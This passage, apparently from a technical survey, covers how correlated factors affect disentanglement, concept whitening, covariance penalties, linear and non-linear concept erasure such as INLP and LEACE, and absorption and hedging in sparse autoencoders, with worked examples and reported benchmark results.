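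The method needs labels for at least some images, and someone has to decide in advance which correlations the model should not use. The swapping works only for attributes with discrete values, and it requires more resources as the number of attributes and values grows.

### Requiring only that every combination be possible

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) replaces the independence requirement with a weaker one, that the factors have factorised support. The support of a distribution is the set of values with non-zero probability, and it is factorised if every combination of the factors' values can occur, however rarely. For example, if cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, animal and background are correlated, but their support is still factorised as long as cows sometimes stand on sand and camels on grass.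 This condition resembles causal separability, but it applies to the data instead of to pairs of words.

To turn this into a training penalty, they compare the codes S in a batch of images with S×, the set of all combinations of their coordinates. The penalty is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets:

d(S, S×) = max over z in S× of ( min over z′ in S of ‖z − z′‖ )

The penalty measures how far the most distant combination lies from its nearest real code. The two binary factors that agree 80% of the time have a distance of zero once all four combinations appear, although they still share 0.28 bits of information. If two factors range over a square with sides of length 1, rotating the code by 45 degrees leaves the corners of the box around the square empty, so the distance rises to 0.5. With many factors, most combinations never appear in the data, so Roth and colleagues apply the penalty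 to pairs of dimensions and add the results.

Roth and colleagues trained over 20,000 models on images in which one, two or three pairs of factors were correlated, or one factor was correlated with all the others. The table gives results for β-VAE with and without the extra penalty. The score is DCI disentanglement, which is 100 when each code dimension helps to predict only one factor. They measured it on images in which the factors were uncorrelated.

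| Data set | Training correlations | β-VAE | β-VAE with support penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | None | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| Shapes3D | One factor with all others | 38.0 | 63.5 |
| dSprites | None | 32.2 | 49.9 |
| dSprites | One factor with all others | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| MPI3D | None | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| MPI3D | One factor with all others | 11.8 | 16.1 |

The penalty helped in every case, but correlated factors in dSprites and MPI3D remained badly entangled. It also helped when the factors were uncorrelated, which suggests that it does more than correct for dependence. On Shapes3D, it made the factors easier to predict after their correlations changed, especially when the change was large. Models with more factorised support also tended to have better disentanglement scores. Measuring this factorisation requires no labels, so it may help researchers choose among runs, which Locatello and colleagues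 found difficult.

The impossibility theorem still applies to factorised support. The warped rotation in the proof maps the range of the factors onto itself, so every combination remains possible afterwards. Roth and colleagues therefore still rely on the tendency of encoder–decoder networks to find the right factors. The penalty also depends on rare combinations appearing in each batch. A combination that occurs in 1 of 1,000 images appears in only about 6% of batches of 64, and the method treats it as missing in the others.

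### What would make dependent factors identifiable

Factors are identifiable if the data determine them up to harmless changes, such as reordering or rescaling. Allowing the factors to be dependent makes this harder, because any mixture of them is then also a valid candidate, with its own pattern of dependence. Two results from 2026 show what kinds of extra assumptions can make dependent factors identifiable.

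Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require orthogonality in the effects of the factors instead of independence in their values. If f is the function that turns factors into an image, then at every point

(∂f/∂z_i) · (∂f/∂z_j) = 0 for i ≠ j

So a small change in one factor alters the image in a direction perpendicular to the effect of changing any other factor. They prove that the factors are identifiable if this holds, if all combinations of factor values are possible, and if a technical condition rules out variation that appears only when several factors change together.

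Their example of a ball on a rectangular field shows why orthogonality alone is not enough. One can describe the ball's position by its two coordinates x and y, or by its distance r and angle θ from a fixed point. Both descriptions satisfy the orthogonality condition, since moving outwards is perpendicular to moving around the point. But every x can occur with every y, whereas the largest distances occur only at angles that point to a corner. The requirement that all combinations be possible therefore selects x and y. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, it would select r and θ.

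Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It is compatible with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which rules out success only without further assumptions. Simon and colleagues add the assumption that different factors have orthogonal effects on the image, and how often real factors meet it is an open question. For example, making a disc with blurred edges brighter and making it larger both brighten the pixels near its edge, so the two effects are not orthogonal, although most people would call brightness and size separate factors.

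*Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) instead uses variation between data sources, or domains. It assumes that a fixed matrix mixes the components and that each domain rescales them by different amounts. Across domains, a single component then changes only in scale, whereas the make-up of a mixture changes. With enough variety in the rescaling, the components are identifiable up to order, scale and a sign that may differ between domains. In the worst-case analysis, (n + 3 choose 4) domains are sufficient for n components, which is 5 for two components and 715 for ten. That many are not necessary, and according to the paper, far fewer should be enough in practice. The theorem covers linear mixtures, so it does not apply directly to images.

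### Scores that assume independence

Correlated factors also affect how researchers measure success. The mutual information gap, a score that Chen and colleagues introduced, finds the two code dimensions that reveal most about each factor v and computes

(I(z_best; v) − I(z_second; v)) / H(v)

H(v) is the entropy of v, the number of bits needed to specify it. The score is the average over all factors and should be 1 for a perfect code. But for the binary factors that agree 80% of the time, the code Z₁ = A, Z₂ = B scores only (1 − 0.28)/1 = 0.72, because Z₂ equals B and B carries information about A.

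*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that scores also differ in what they count as disentangled. Funke and colleagues and Roth and colleagues avoid the bias from dependence between factors by testing on uncorrelated data. This requires a test set with all the combinations of factors in the right proportions, which is easy to make for artificial shapes but often unavailable for real data.

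Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, replace the comparison between dimensions with two ratios for a code dimension Z and a factor Y:

minimality = I(Z; Y) / I(Z; X), sufficiency = I(Z; Y) / I(Y; X)

where X is the input. Minimality is the share of the information in Z that concerns Y, and sufficiency is the share of the information about Y that Z contains. The overall scores match each dimension with its best factor, and each factor with its best dimension, then average. The code Z₁ = A, Z₂ = B scores 1 on both however strongly A and B depend on each other. If Z₂ instead records whether A and B agree, minimality falls to 0.5 and sufficiency to 0.64.

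In tests with artificial codes, minimality and sufficiency were the only measures that consistently behaved as Almudévar and Ortega had specified for dependent factors. They then trained 36 encoders on each of three image data sets. As the factors became more dependent, the ranking by sufficiency still matched how well a classifier could predict factors from a single dimension, while other scores became less reliable. Some of this agreement is built in, since sufficiency measures what a single dimension reveals. Minimality tracked a separate measure of whether changing one factor affects only its own dimension. Both scores need labelled factors, and estimating them by sorting values into bins does not scale to codes whose parts have many dimensions.

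Strong dependence can also inflate these scores. Suppose A and B agree 99% of the time and both code dimensions store A. Minimality is then 1 and sufficiency is 0.96, close to perfect, although the code has no separate representation of B. In data where A and B are independent, the same code would predict B no better than chance.

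## Removing correlation: whitening, covariance penalties and linear erasure

Statistical independence is hard to measure and harder to enforce, so many methods remove only correlation. This requires just means and covariances, which are easy to estimate, and a single linear map can set the unwanted covariances to zero. Some methods remove the covariances among all the coordinates of a layer, while others remove only those between the layer and one chosen concept.

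### Concept whitening

Whitening makes the coordinates of a layer uncorrelated but does not determine what they represent, because whitened activations stay white after any rotation. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, use this freedom to assign concepts to axes. Their module computes

h̃ = QᵀW(h − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ and QᵀQ = I

where W whitens the activations and Q rotates them. The first k columns of Q, written q₁, …, q_k, are the axes for k chosen concepts. Training picks the rotation that maximises

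Σⱼ (mean of qⱼ · W(h − μ) over example images of concept j)

The module replaces a batch normalisation layer, which rescales each coordinate but leaves the coordinates correlated. Training mostly updates the rest of the network to classify images, but after every 20 batches the algorithm uses the concept images to adjust Q while keeping Q orthogonal. If the network is already trained, one more pass over the data is enough.

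Accuracy changed little on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted by scene type. Across four standard networks, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 percentage points to a gain of 0.2. The extra pass of training may have offset some of the loss in accuracy.

With seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between activations from different concepts fell from 0.74 to 0.05. In a network trained to classify the same concepts without whitening, the average stayed at about 0.74, so good classification did not produce orthogonality. Some of the drop probably comes from subtracting the mean, since activations that share a large mean point in similar directions.

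An axis named after a concept may not represent it. In the second layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, presumably because such an early layer cannot recognise aeroplanes.

Correlated concepts pose a more basic problem, because the axes must be uncorrelated and so cannot all match their concepts. Suppose two equally common concepts have a correlation of 0.6 and the layer represents both exactly. If the example images are typical, the best rotation gives each axis a correlation of 0.95 with its own concept and 0.32 with the other. For concepts with a correlation of 0.9, the figures are 0.85 and 0.53. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strict for pairs such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest giving each group of related concepts its own subspace and requiring zero correlation only between groups.

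### Covariance penalties in self-supervised learning

Many self-supervised methods learn from unlabelled images by training a network to produce similar vectors for two distorted versions of the same picture, such as two different crops. The network could do this trivially by giving every picture the same vector. Barlow Twins and VICReg, both introduced in 2021, prevent this by controlling variances and covariances.

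Barlow Twins computes Cᵢⱼ, the correlation across a batch of pictures between feature i of the first version and feature j of the second. It minimises

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum makes each feature agree across the two versions, and the second decorrelates different features. VICReg instead minimises a weighted sum of three terms, where z and z′ are the vectors for the two versions and d is their number of features:

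- **Invariance:** the mean of ‖z − z′‖².
- **Variance:** (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sd(zⱼ)), which penalises any feature whose standard deviation falls below 1.
- **Covariance:** (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)².

The variance and covariance terms apply to each version separately.

Driving the covariance term to zero guarantees only that the penalised features are uncorrelated. Both methods apply their penalties to the output of a projector, a small extra network that researchers discard after training, keeping its input as the representation. Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) show in *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations* that penalising covariance at the projector's output can make the features at its input pairwise independent.

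Two variables x and y are independent exactly when Cov(f(x), g(y)) = 0 for all bounded functions f and g. A projector that computes many non-linear functions of each feature can therefore expose dependence that doesn't show up in the features' own covariance. For points spread uniformly on the unit circle, for example, x and y have zero covariance, but x² and y² have a covariance of −1/8. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion combines the squares of many such covariances, and Mialon and colleagues use it to connect the covariance of the projector's outputs to the independence of the features.

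The result depends on the projector, because a linear projector can satisfy the penalty by doing the whitening itself, which leaves the representation as correlated as before. The argument also concerns only pairs of features, so it does not rule out joint dependence, such as that among two coin tosses and their XOR.

*Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (2023) adds the variance and covariance terms to ordinary supervised training, at the inputs to the network's last layer. Because the penalty acts directly on these features, even a perfect score guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. None of these penalties specifies which properties to separate, so a single feature may still mix several concepts.

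### Erasing a concept by repeated projection

Concept erasure removes one concept from the activations while changing everything else as little as possible. Researchers use it, for example, to stop a classifier from relying on gender or to test whether a model depends on a concept.

In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the ablation step from the first section. The method trains a linear classifier for the concept, ablates the classifier's direction, trains a new classifier on what is left, and continues until the classifiers do no better than chance.

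INLP can remove far too much. Suppose the activations are h = (c₁, c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the strengths of two concepts, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A linear probe for the first concept finds the direction (1, 0). Ablating it leaves (0, c₂), but c₂ still predicts c₁ with a correlation of 0.6. The next probe therefore finds (0, 1), and ablating that direction leaves nothing, so erasing the first concept has also erased the second completely.

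### When no linear classifier can find the concept

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give an exact condition for linear erasure. They prove that three statements are equivalent:

- No linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess, whichever convex loss function measures the errors.
- The mean activation is the same for every value of the concept.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the concept.

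For a yes-or-no concept z that is present with probability p, the last two are equivalent because

Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations with and without the concept. To see that equal means defeat every linear classifier, replace each activation with the mean of its class. By Jensen's inequality this cannot increase the average convex loss, and if the means are equal, the classifier now makes the same guess every time. Conversely, suppose the means differ. Start a logistic classifier from the best constant guess, with its weight vector w at zero. The gradient of its loss with respect to w is −Cov(h, z), so a small step along the covariance improves on the constant guess.

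Many linear maps satisfy the condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. With s = Cov(h, z), it computes

r(h) = h − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

Here Σ⁻¹s is the reading direction that linear regression would find for the concept, and s is proportional to the difference of means. LEACE therefore measures the concept along Σ⁻¹s and subtracts it along s.

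In the example, s = (1, 0.6) and the result is

r(h) = (0, c₂ − 0.6c₁)

The first concept is now uncorrelated with everything that remains. For a continuous concept like this one, the guarantee covers regression with squared error. What remains of the second concept, c₂ − 0.6c₁, has a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so a linear probe can still recover 64% of the variance of c₂. No other linear erasure can preserve more, because the missing 36% is the part of c₂ that c₁ predicts. In general, if two concepts have correlation ρ, a linear probe can recover at most 1 − ρ² of the variance of one after the other is erased, which is 19% at a correlation of 0.9.

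The two methods differ greatly in practice. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from single layers of the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of 768 dimensions and a classifier could still detect the concept, whereas LEACE removed 17. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), INLP also failed to erase a signal for whether a language model's answer is correct. After 32 rounds, probes on the three larger of the five models still scored 0.72–0.75, where 0.5 is chance. R-LACE, which optimizes a projection against a linear classifier trained to recover the concept, brought the score close to chance in all five.

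Erasure methods damage other information to different degrees, so estimates of how much a model relies on a concept can depend on the method used. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an earlier method that also guarantees linear erasure but ignores correlations between coordinates. Removing random subspaces of the same size had no visible effect.

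Even LEACE can disrupt a model more than losing the concept would by itself. In Pythia 12B, the error reached 3.20 bits, worse than the 2.66 bits from predicting tokens by their frequency alone.

### What erasure costs a correlated task

Erasing a concept that is correlated with a model's task usually makes the task harder. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 19,237 chest X-rays, using activations from RAD-DINO, a vision model trained on such images. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the erased concept was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has had treatment. The correlation between the two, calculated from the paper's counts, is about 0.54, close to the 0.6 in the worked example.

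They also prove that linear erasure cannot hide the tube both across all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis. The covariance between activations and the tube label z has two parts:

Cov(h, z) = (average covariance within each diagnosis) + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Here q is the share of images with a collapsed lung, μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations with and without it, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of those two groups that have a tube. LEACE makes the total zero. If the diagnosis is still linearly readable (μ₁ ≠ μ₀) and related to the tube (ρ₁ ≠ ρ₀), the second part is not zero, so the first part must cancel it. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the activations therefore still predict whether there is a tube.

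He and colleagues therefore modified LEACE to remove the covariance within each diagnosis instead. This is a linear counterpart of the conditional independence that Funke and colleagues proposed for disentangled representations. The table gives the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. For the tube, it gives the result from the better of a linear and a non-linear probe.

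| What the probe predicts | Original | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, non-linear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, diagnosis known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Standard LEACE made it much harder for a linear probe to predict the diagnosis, but it hid the tube no better among patients whose diagnosis was known. The extra loss in the linear probe's performance protected only against guessing the tube from the diagnosis. A non-linear probe could still predict the diagnosis almost as well as before, so most of the information remained in a form that linear probes cannot use.

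The modified method's advantage depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, most of them weakly related, it helped mainly in the most strongly related third. In the most weakly related third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one.

Another method, proposed for medical images, predicts each activation from the sensitive label and subtracts the prediction. On the X-rays, this made the tube *easier* for a non-linear probe to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising the probe's score by 0.066 to 0.142 across three vision models. The subtracted vector includes the average difference between healthy and collapsed lungs, so the method shifts the activations for every image with a tube by an amount largely unrelated to the tube.

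The same conflict may explain a result in *LEACE*. After Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often it correctly identified men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Erasure had equalised the mean activations for men and women overall, but not within each profession.

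Correlation also makes it hard to say when erasure has succeeded. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model that uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. After the direction for grammatical number is erased, the choice of verb still reveals the number completely (0.88 bits). Removing that information would mean erasing the verb too. Guerner and colleagues therefore test erasure on artificial activations that combine the number component from one context with the remainder from another, which breaks the correlation. Measured this way, the subspaces found by LEACE accounted for an average of 64% of the information about grammatical and sentiment concepts in GPT-2 and Llama 2. The researchers could not tell whether the rest was due to correlated features or to a non-linear encoding.

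### What non-linear probes recover

As with the points on a circle, zero covariance rules out only a linear relation, and non-linear probes still recover a lot of information about a concept from real activations. After He and colleagues applied LEACE to four vision models' activations on the celebrity photographs, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the erasure. It scored 0.54–0.55 on new images, because means estimated from a sample are never exact. A small non-linear network scored 0.86–0.90 on the same new images.

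*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tests linear erasure on gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters. After erasure, a newly trained non-linear probe still beat always guessing the more common class, by about 19 percentage points on average for LEACE and 14 for INLP. Erasure removed nearly all the information about sycophancy, so these averages understate how much survives for gender and safety.

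Their own method trains a non-linear probe and moves each activation to weaken the probe's prediction, but only along directions in which nearby real activations vary. It retrains the probe at intervals during this process. After two linear preprocessing steps, the method reduced the average advantage to zero in 37 of 39 cases while lowering accuracy on a related control concept by at most 3 points. In the other two cases, no version stayed within that limit. The zero result applies to one type of probe, so another type might recover more.

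Correlation also limits non-linear erasure. Avitan and colleagues erased 40 attributes from photographs of faces. Under the stricter of two limits on damage, the method gave acceptable results for 39 attributes when the control concepts were those least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were those most correlated with it.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give a guarantee against all probes. They train an encoder to produce an output that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original activation from this output and the concept's value. If both succeed perfectly, the output keeps all the information in the activation except the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of all the other information. Otherwise the mutual-information floor applies, and complete erasure also removes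 some of the information correlated with the concept.

In the biographies, for instance, gender and profession are dependent, so the guarantee does not cover them. Even so, after the method reduced gender prediction to about chance, a probe on BERT's erased activations predicted professions with about 74% accuracy, compared with 61% for the best competing method.

### Making existing concept vectors orthogonal

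A less invasive option is to leave the activations alone and adjust the concept vectors. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from vectors that are essentially differences of means. They then fine-tune all the vectors together to minimise

L + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L is the original loss for fitting the vectors, which are the rows of C. The second term is the sum of squared differences between their dot products and those of a perfectly orthogonal set, and α sets the balance between the two terms. For 40 facial attributes in two image classifiers, the vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal, and their average ability to detect the attributes fell only slightly. Detection of individual attributes changed more. In one of the classifiers, it improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". A very large α produced orthogonal vectors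 that no longer matched their concepts.

To test the vectors, Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier learned to rely on the timestamp. They also added a white box to half the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Suppressing the original timestamp vector reduced the reliance somewhat but lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Suppressing the orthogonal vector preserved accuracy on pictures with and without a timestamp. In an image generator, adding the original vector for "necktie" also added moustaches and glasses, while the orthogonal one added the tie with much less effect on the face.

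Orthogonalising can correct concept vectors or distort them, depending on why they overlap. Suppose the network writes two concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the concepts have a correlation of 0.6 in the data. Their differences of means then point along (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), with a cosine of 0.88. The nearest orthogonal pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), so orthogonalising recovers the original directions. The timestamp and the box may well be such a case, since the researchers created the correlation between them.

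Now suppose the concepts are independent but the network represents them along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The differences of means are already correct, and orthogonalising them replaces the first with (0.95, −0.32). Adding that vector to an activation adds 1.19 units of the first concept and subtracts 0.40 units of the second, whereas adding the original vector changes only the first.

If both concepts are labelled, it isn't necessary to know which case applies. A linear regression of the activations on all the labels at once estimates each concept's writing direction while holding the others fixed. It recovers the correct vectors in both examples, whether or not they are orthogonal. It fails if a correlated concept has no labels, or if two concepts occur together so often that the data contain too few exceptions to tell them apart.

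## Orthogonality penalties in sparse autoencoders

The methods for orthogonalising concept vectors start from labelled concepts. Sparse autoencoders learn their directions without labels, so researchers who want orthogonal directions have to build that requirement into training. The main argument for doing so is that ordinary training encourages errors when features are nested or correlated.

### What the training objective rewards

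A sparse autoencoder computes a list of strengths f from an activation h and then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = σ(Eh + b), ĥ = Df + c

The rows of E are the encoder vectors of the dictionary's entries, and the columns of D are their decoder vectors. The vectors b and c are offsets, and σ sets most strengths to zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the original version, σ is a ReLU and S is the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some activations can use more entries than others.

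This objective favours any dictionary that reconstructs activations well from a few active entries, whether or not the entries match the network's features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained an autoencoder with four entries on sums of four perpendicular features. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but did not separate two of them when one occurred only with the other.

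### Absorption

Suppose p is the feature "starts with S" and c is the feature for the word "short". They are perpendicular and have length 1. As in the experiment, the general feature occurs in 25% of activations and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. So 20% of activations equal p, 5% equal p + c, and the rest are zero. Two dictionaries reconstruct all of them perfectly:

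| Decoder vectors | Strengths for p | Strengths for p + c | Average number of active entries | Average sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The sparsity term therefore determines which dictionary training prefers, and it is lower for the second. The first entry of that dictionary appears to detect words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. The first entry keeps p as its decoder vector, but its encoder vector becomes p − c, whose dot product with p + c is zero.

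In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that both the L1 penalty and TopK favour absorption over the orthogonal solution when reconstruction is equally good. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) adds that absorption replaces two nested features, such as "starts with S" and "short", with two that never occur together, "starts with S but is not short" and "short". The mutually exclusive pair is stable under the objective, whereas a nested pair is unstable unless the two features' directions coincide.

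Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. One entry was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where an entry for that word was active. Ablating the "short" entry reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than ablating any other entry. The effect disappeared once they removed the entry's component along a linear probe for the letter, so this component had supplied the first-letter information. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

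An absorbing entry need not closely resemble the general one. The "short" entry had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main entry's, but its activation was about five times as strong. In the example, if the specific feature were eight times as strong as the general one, the absorbing entry would have a cosine of 1/√65 ≈ 0.12 with p.

### Hedging

Absorption requires a dictionary wide enough to have an entry for each feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, study dictionaries that are too narrow. For example, a dictionary for the same activations might have only one entry, with a vector of length 1 and no offsets. If that vector is p, it reconstructs p exactly but leaves a squared error of 1 for p + c, so the average error across the activations is 0.05. The best vector, about 0.97p + 0.23c, leaves squared errors of 0.05 for p and 0.55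 for p + c, which lowers the average to 0.038.

The reconstruction term thus rewards mixing some of the specific feature into the general one, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. When they trained an autoencoder with these probabilities, the component along c was about a quarter of the component along p, close to the calculated ratio of 0.24. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent hedging, because c occurs only with p and mixing it in does not make the entry active more often.

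Hedging can also occur between features that are not nested. If two features are negatively correlated, the entry for one acquires a *negative* component of the other. Either way, steering with the entry changes both features.

Language models probably have more features than any existing dictionary has entries, and most of those features are correlated with others, so hedging should be common. To measure it, Chanin and colleagues added 64 entries to trained autoencoders, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones. Hedging in Gemma 2 2B was much greater in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer entries, but some remained even at 65,536. In one case, they added a single entry, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old entry whose decoder vector lost the largest component along the new direction represented "rel", the HTML attribute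 that such links use.

### Building in a hierarchy

Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but encourages absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, tackle absorption by assuming that some features are more general than others. They minimise a sum over several sizes n,

Σₙ βₙ (‖h − ĥₙ‖² + λSₙ)

where ĥₙ is the reconstruction from the first n entries only, and every weight βₙ is 1 in the standard version. The first entries have to reconstruct each activation by themselves. An entry for S that stayed silent on "short" would leave a large error at that level, so training discourages absorption.

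However, the first level is a narrow dictionary, so it suffers from hedging. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general entry's encoder vector, while hedging adds it. Chanin and colleagues adjusted the weight on each level to make the two errors cancel. With one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the first level gave an almost perfect dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, they gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level. This did better than equal weights and an ordinary autoencoder on several benchmarks, but a single set of weights cannot balance the two errors for every group of features.

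Identifying which entry is the parent of which is a separate problem. The usual criterion is coverage, which requires the parent to be active whenever the child is. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that coverage is necessary but not sufficient, because an entry that is active very often will cover many unrelated ones. Absorption causes the criterion to miss true parents, because the general entry is inactive exactly where the specific one is active.

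A strong sparsity penalty can also eliminate the specific features altogether. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens if each active entry costs λ. Suppose k related features are active, and each differs from a shared direction by a vector of length α, with these differences perpendicular to one another. Separate entries reconstruct everything at a cost of kλ. A single shared entry costs λ plus a squared error of kα², so it is cheaper when

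λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For three features with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375.

### Tests with known features

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so it is hard to tell whether a dictionary is wrong or just unexpected. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies with three levels below the root, where a child is active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. There are also other correlations between features across the data, and on average 34 features are active at once.

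They trained five kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 entries each and matched every entry to the closest true feature. The best kind, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. F1 combines the share of an entry's detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects, and a perfect score is 1. Linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974.

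Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of feature recovery. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best despite reconstructing activations poorly. The matching pursuit autoencoder, which chooses its entries one at a time, reconstructed them best but recovered the features badly. Stronger correlations generally improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging.

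The features in this benchmark are linear by construction, so these failures cannot come from non-linear representations. Some of them occur because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the dictionary a quarter the size of the feature set to imitate language models. They did not test an autoencoder with an orthogonality penalty. The benchmark would probably suit such a penalty, because its feature directions are random vectors that are then pushed further apart, but it wouldn't show how well the penalty works on features whose directions overlap for a reason.

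### OrtSAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a penalty on similar decoder vectors to a BatchTopK autoencoder. They want to reduce absorption and also composition, in which a single entry for "red square" replaces separate entries for "red" and "square". Both errors produce decoder vectors with high cosine similarity. The penalty is

L = average over entries i of ( max over j ≠ i of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) )²

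where dᵢ is the decoder vector of entry i. It therefore acts on each entry's nearest neighbour. In the absorption example, it is 0 for the dictionary p and c, and 0.5 for the dictionary p and (p + c)/√2.

For 65,536 entries, the full penalty would require about 2.1 billion cosines at every training step. Korznikov and colleagues instead divide the entries at random into eight groups of 8,192 and look for neighbours only within each group, which requires an eighth as many cosines. They draw new groups at each step, so they eventually compare every pair. Because the group size is fixed, the number of cosines grows in proportion to the number of entries instead of its square. Applying the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the weight, works about as well. Training then takes 11% longer than for BatchTopK, or 4% longer with groups of 1,024.

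They trained dictionaries of 65,536 entries on the activations of layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 70 active entries, OrtSAE had these results relative to BatchTopK:

- 9% more distinct features
- 65% less absorption
- 15% less composition
- 6% better removal of spurious correlations

The last test checks whether switching off entries stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender in predicting someone's profession.

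The 9% is the share of OrtSAE's entries that have no counterpart in the BatchTopK dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Only 1.5% of BatchTopK's entries lack a counterpart in OrtSAE. An unmatched OrtSAE entry could be a feature that BatchTopK missed or a product of the penalty.

The composition score also favours orthogonal dictionaries almost by construction. It measures how well a second, smaller autoencoder, trained on the decoder vectors, can reconstruct them. Nearly orthogonal vectors share few components, so a smaller dictionary will reconstruct them poorly whatever they represent. The absorption score is stronger evidence because it relies on independent labels, such as the first letter of a word.

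These results compare OrtSAE with Matryoshka at two other layers. Lower is better for overlap, composition and absorption, and higher is better for the other two measures.

| Model, layer 20 | Autoencoder | Variance explained | Mean cosine with nearest neighbour | Composition | Absorption | Removal of spurious correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
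| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 76.9% | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 72.2% | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 76.2% | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

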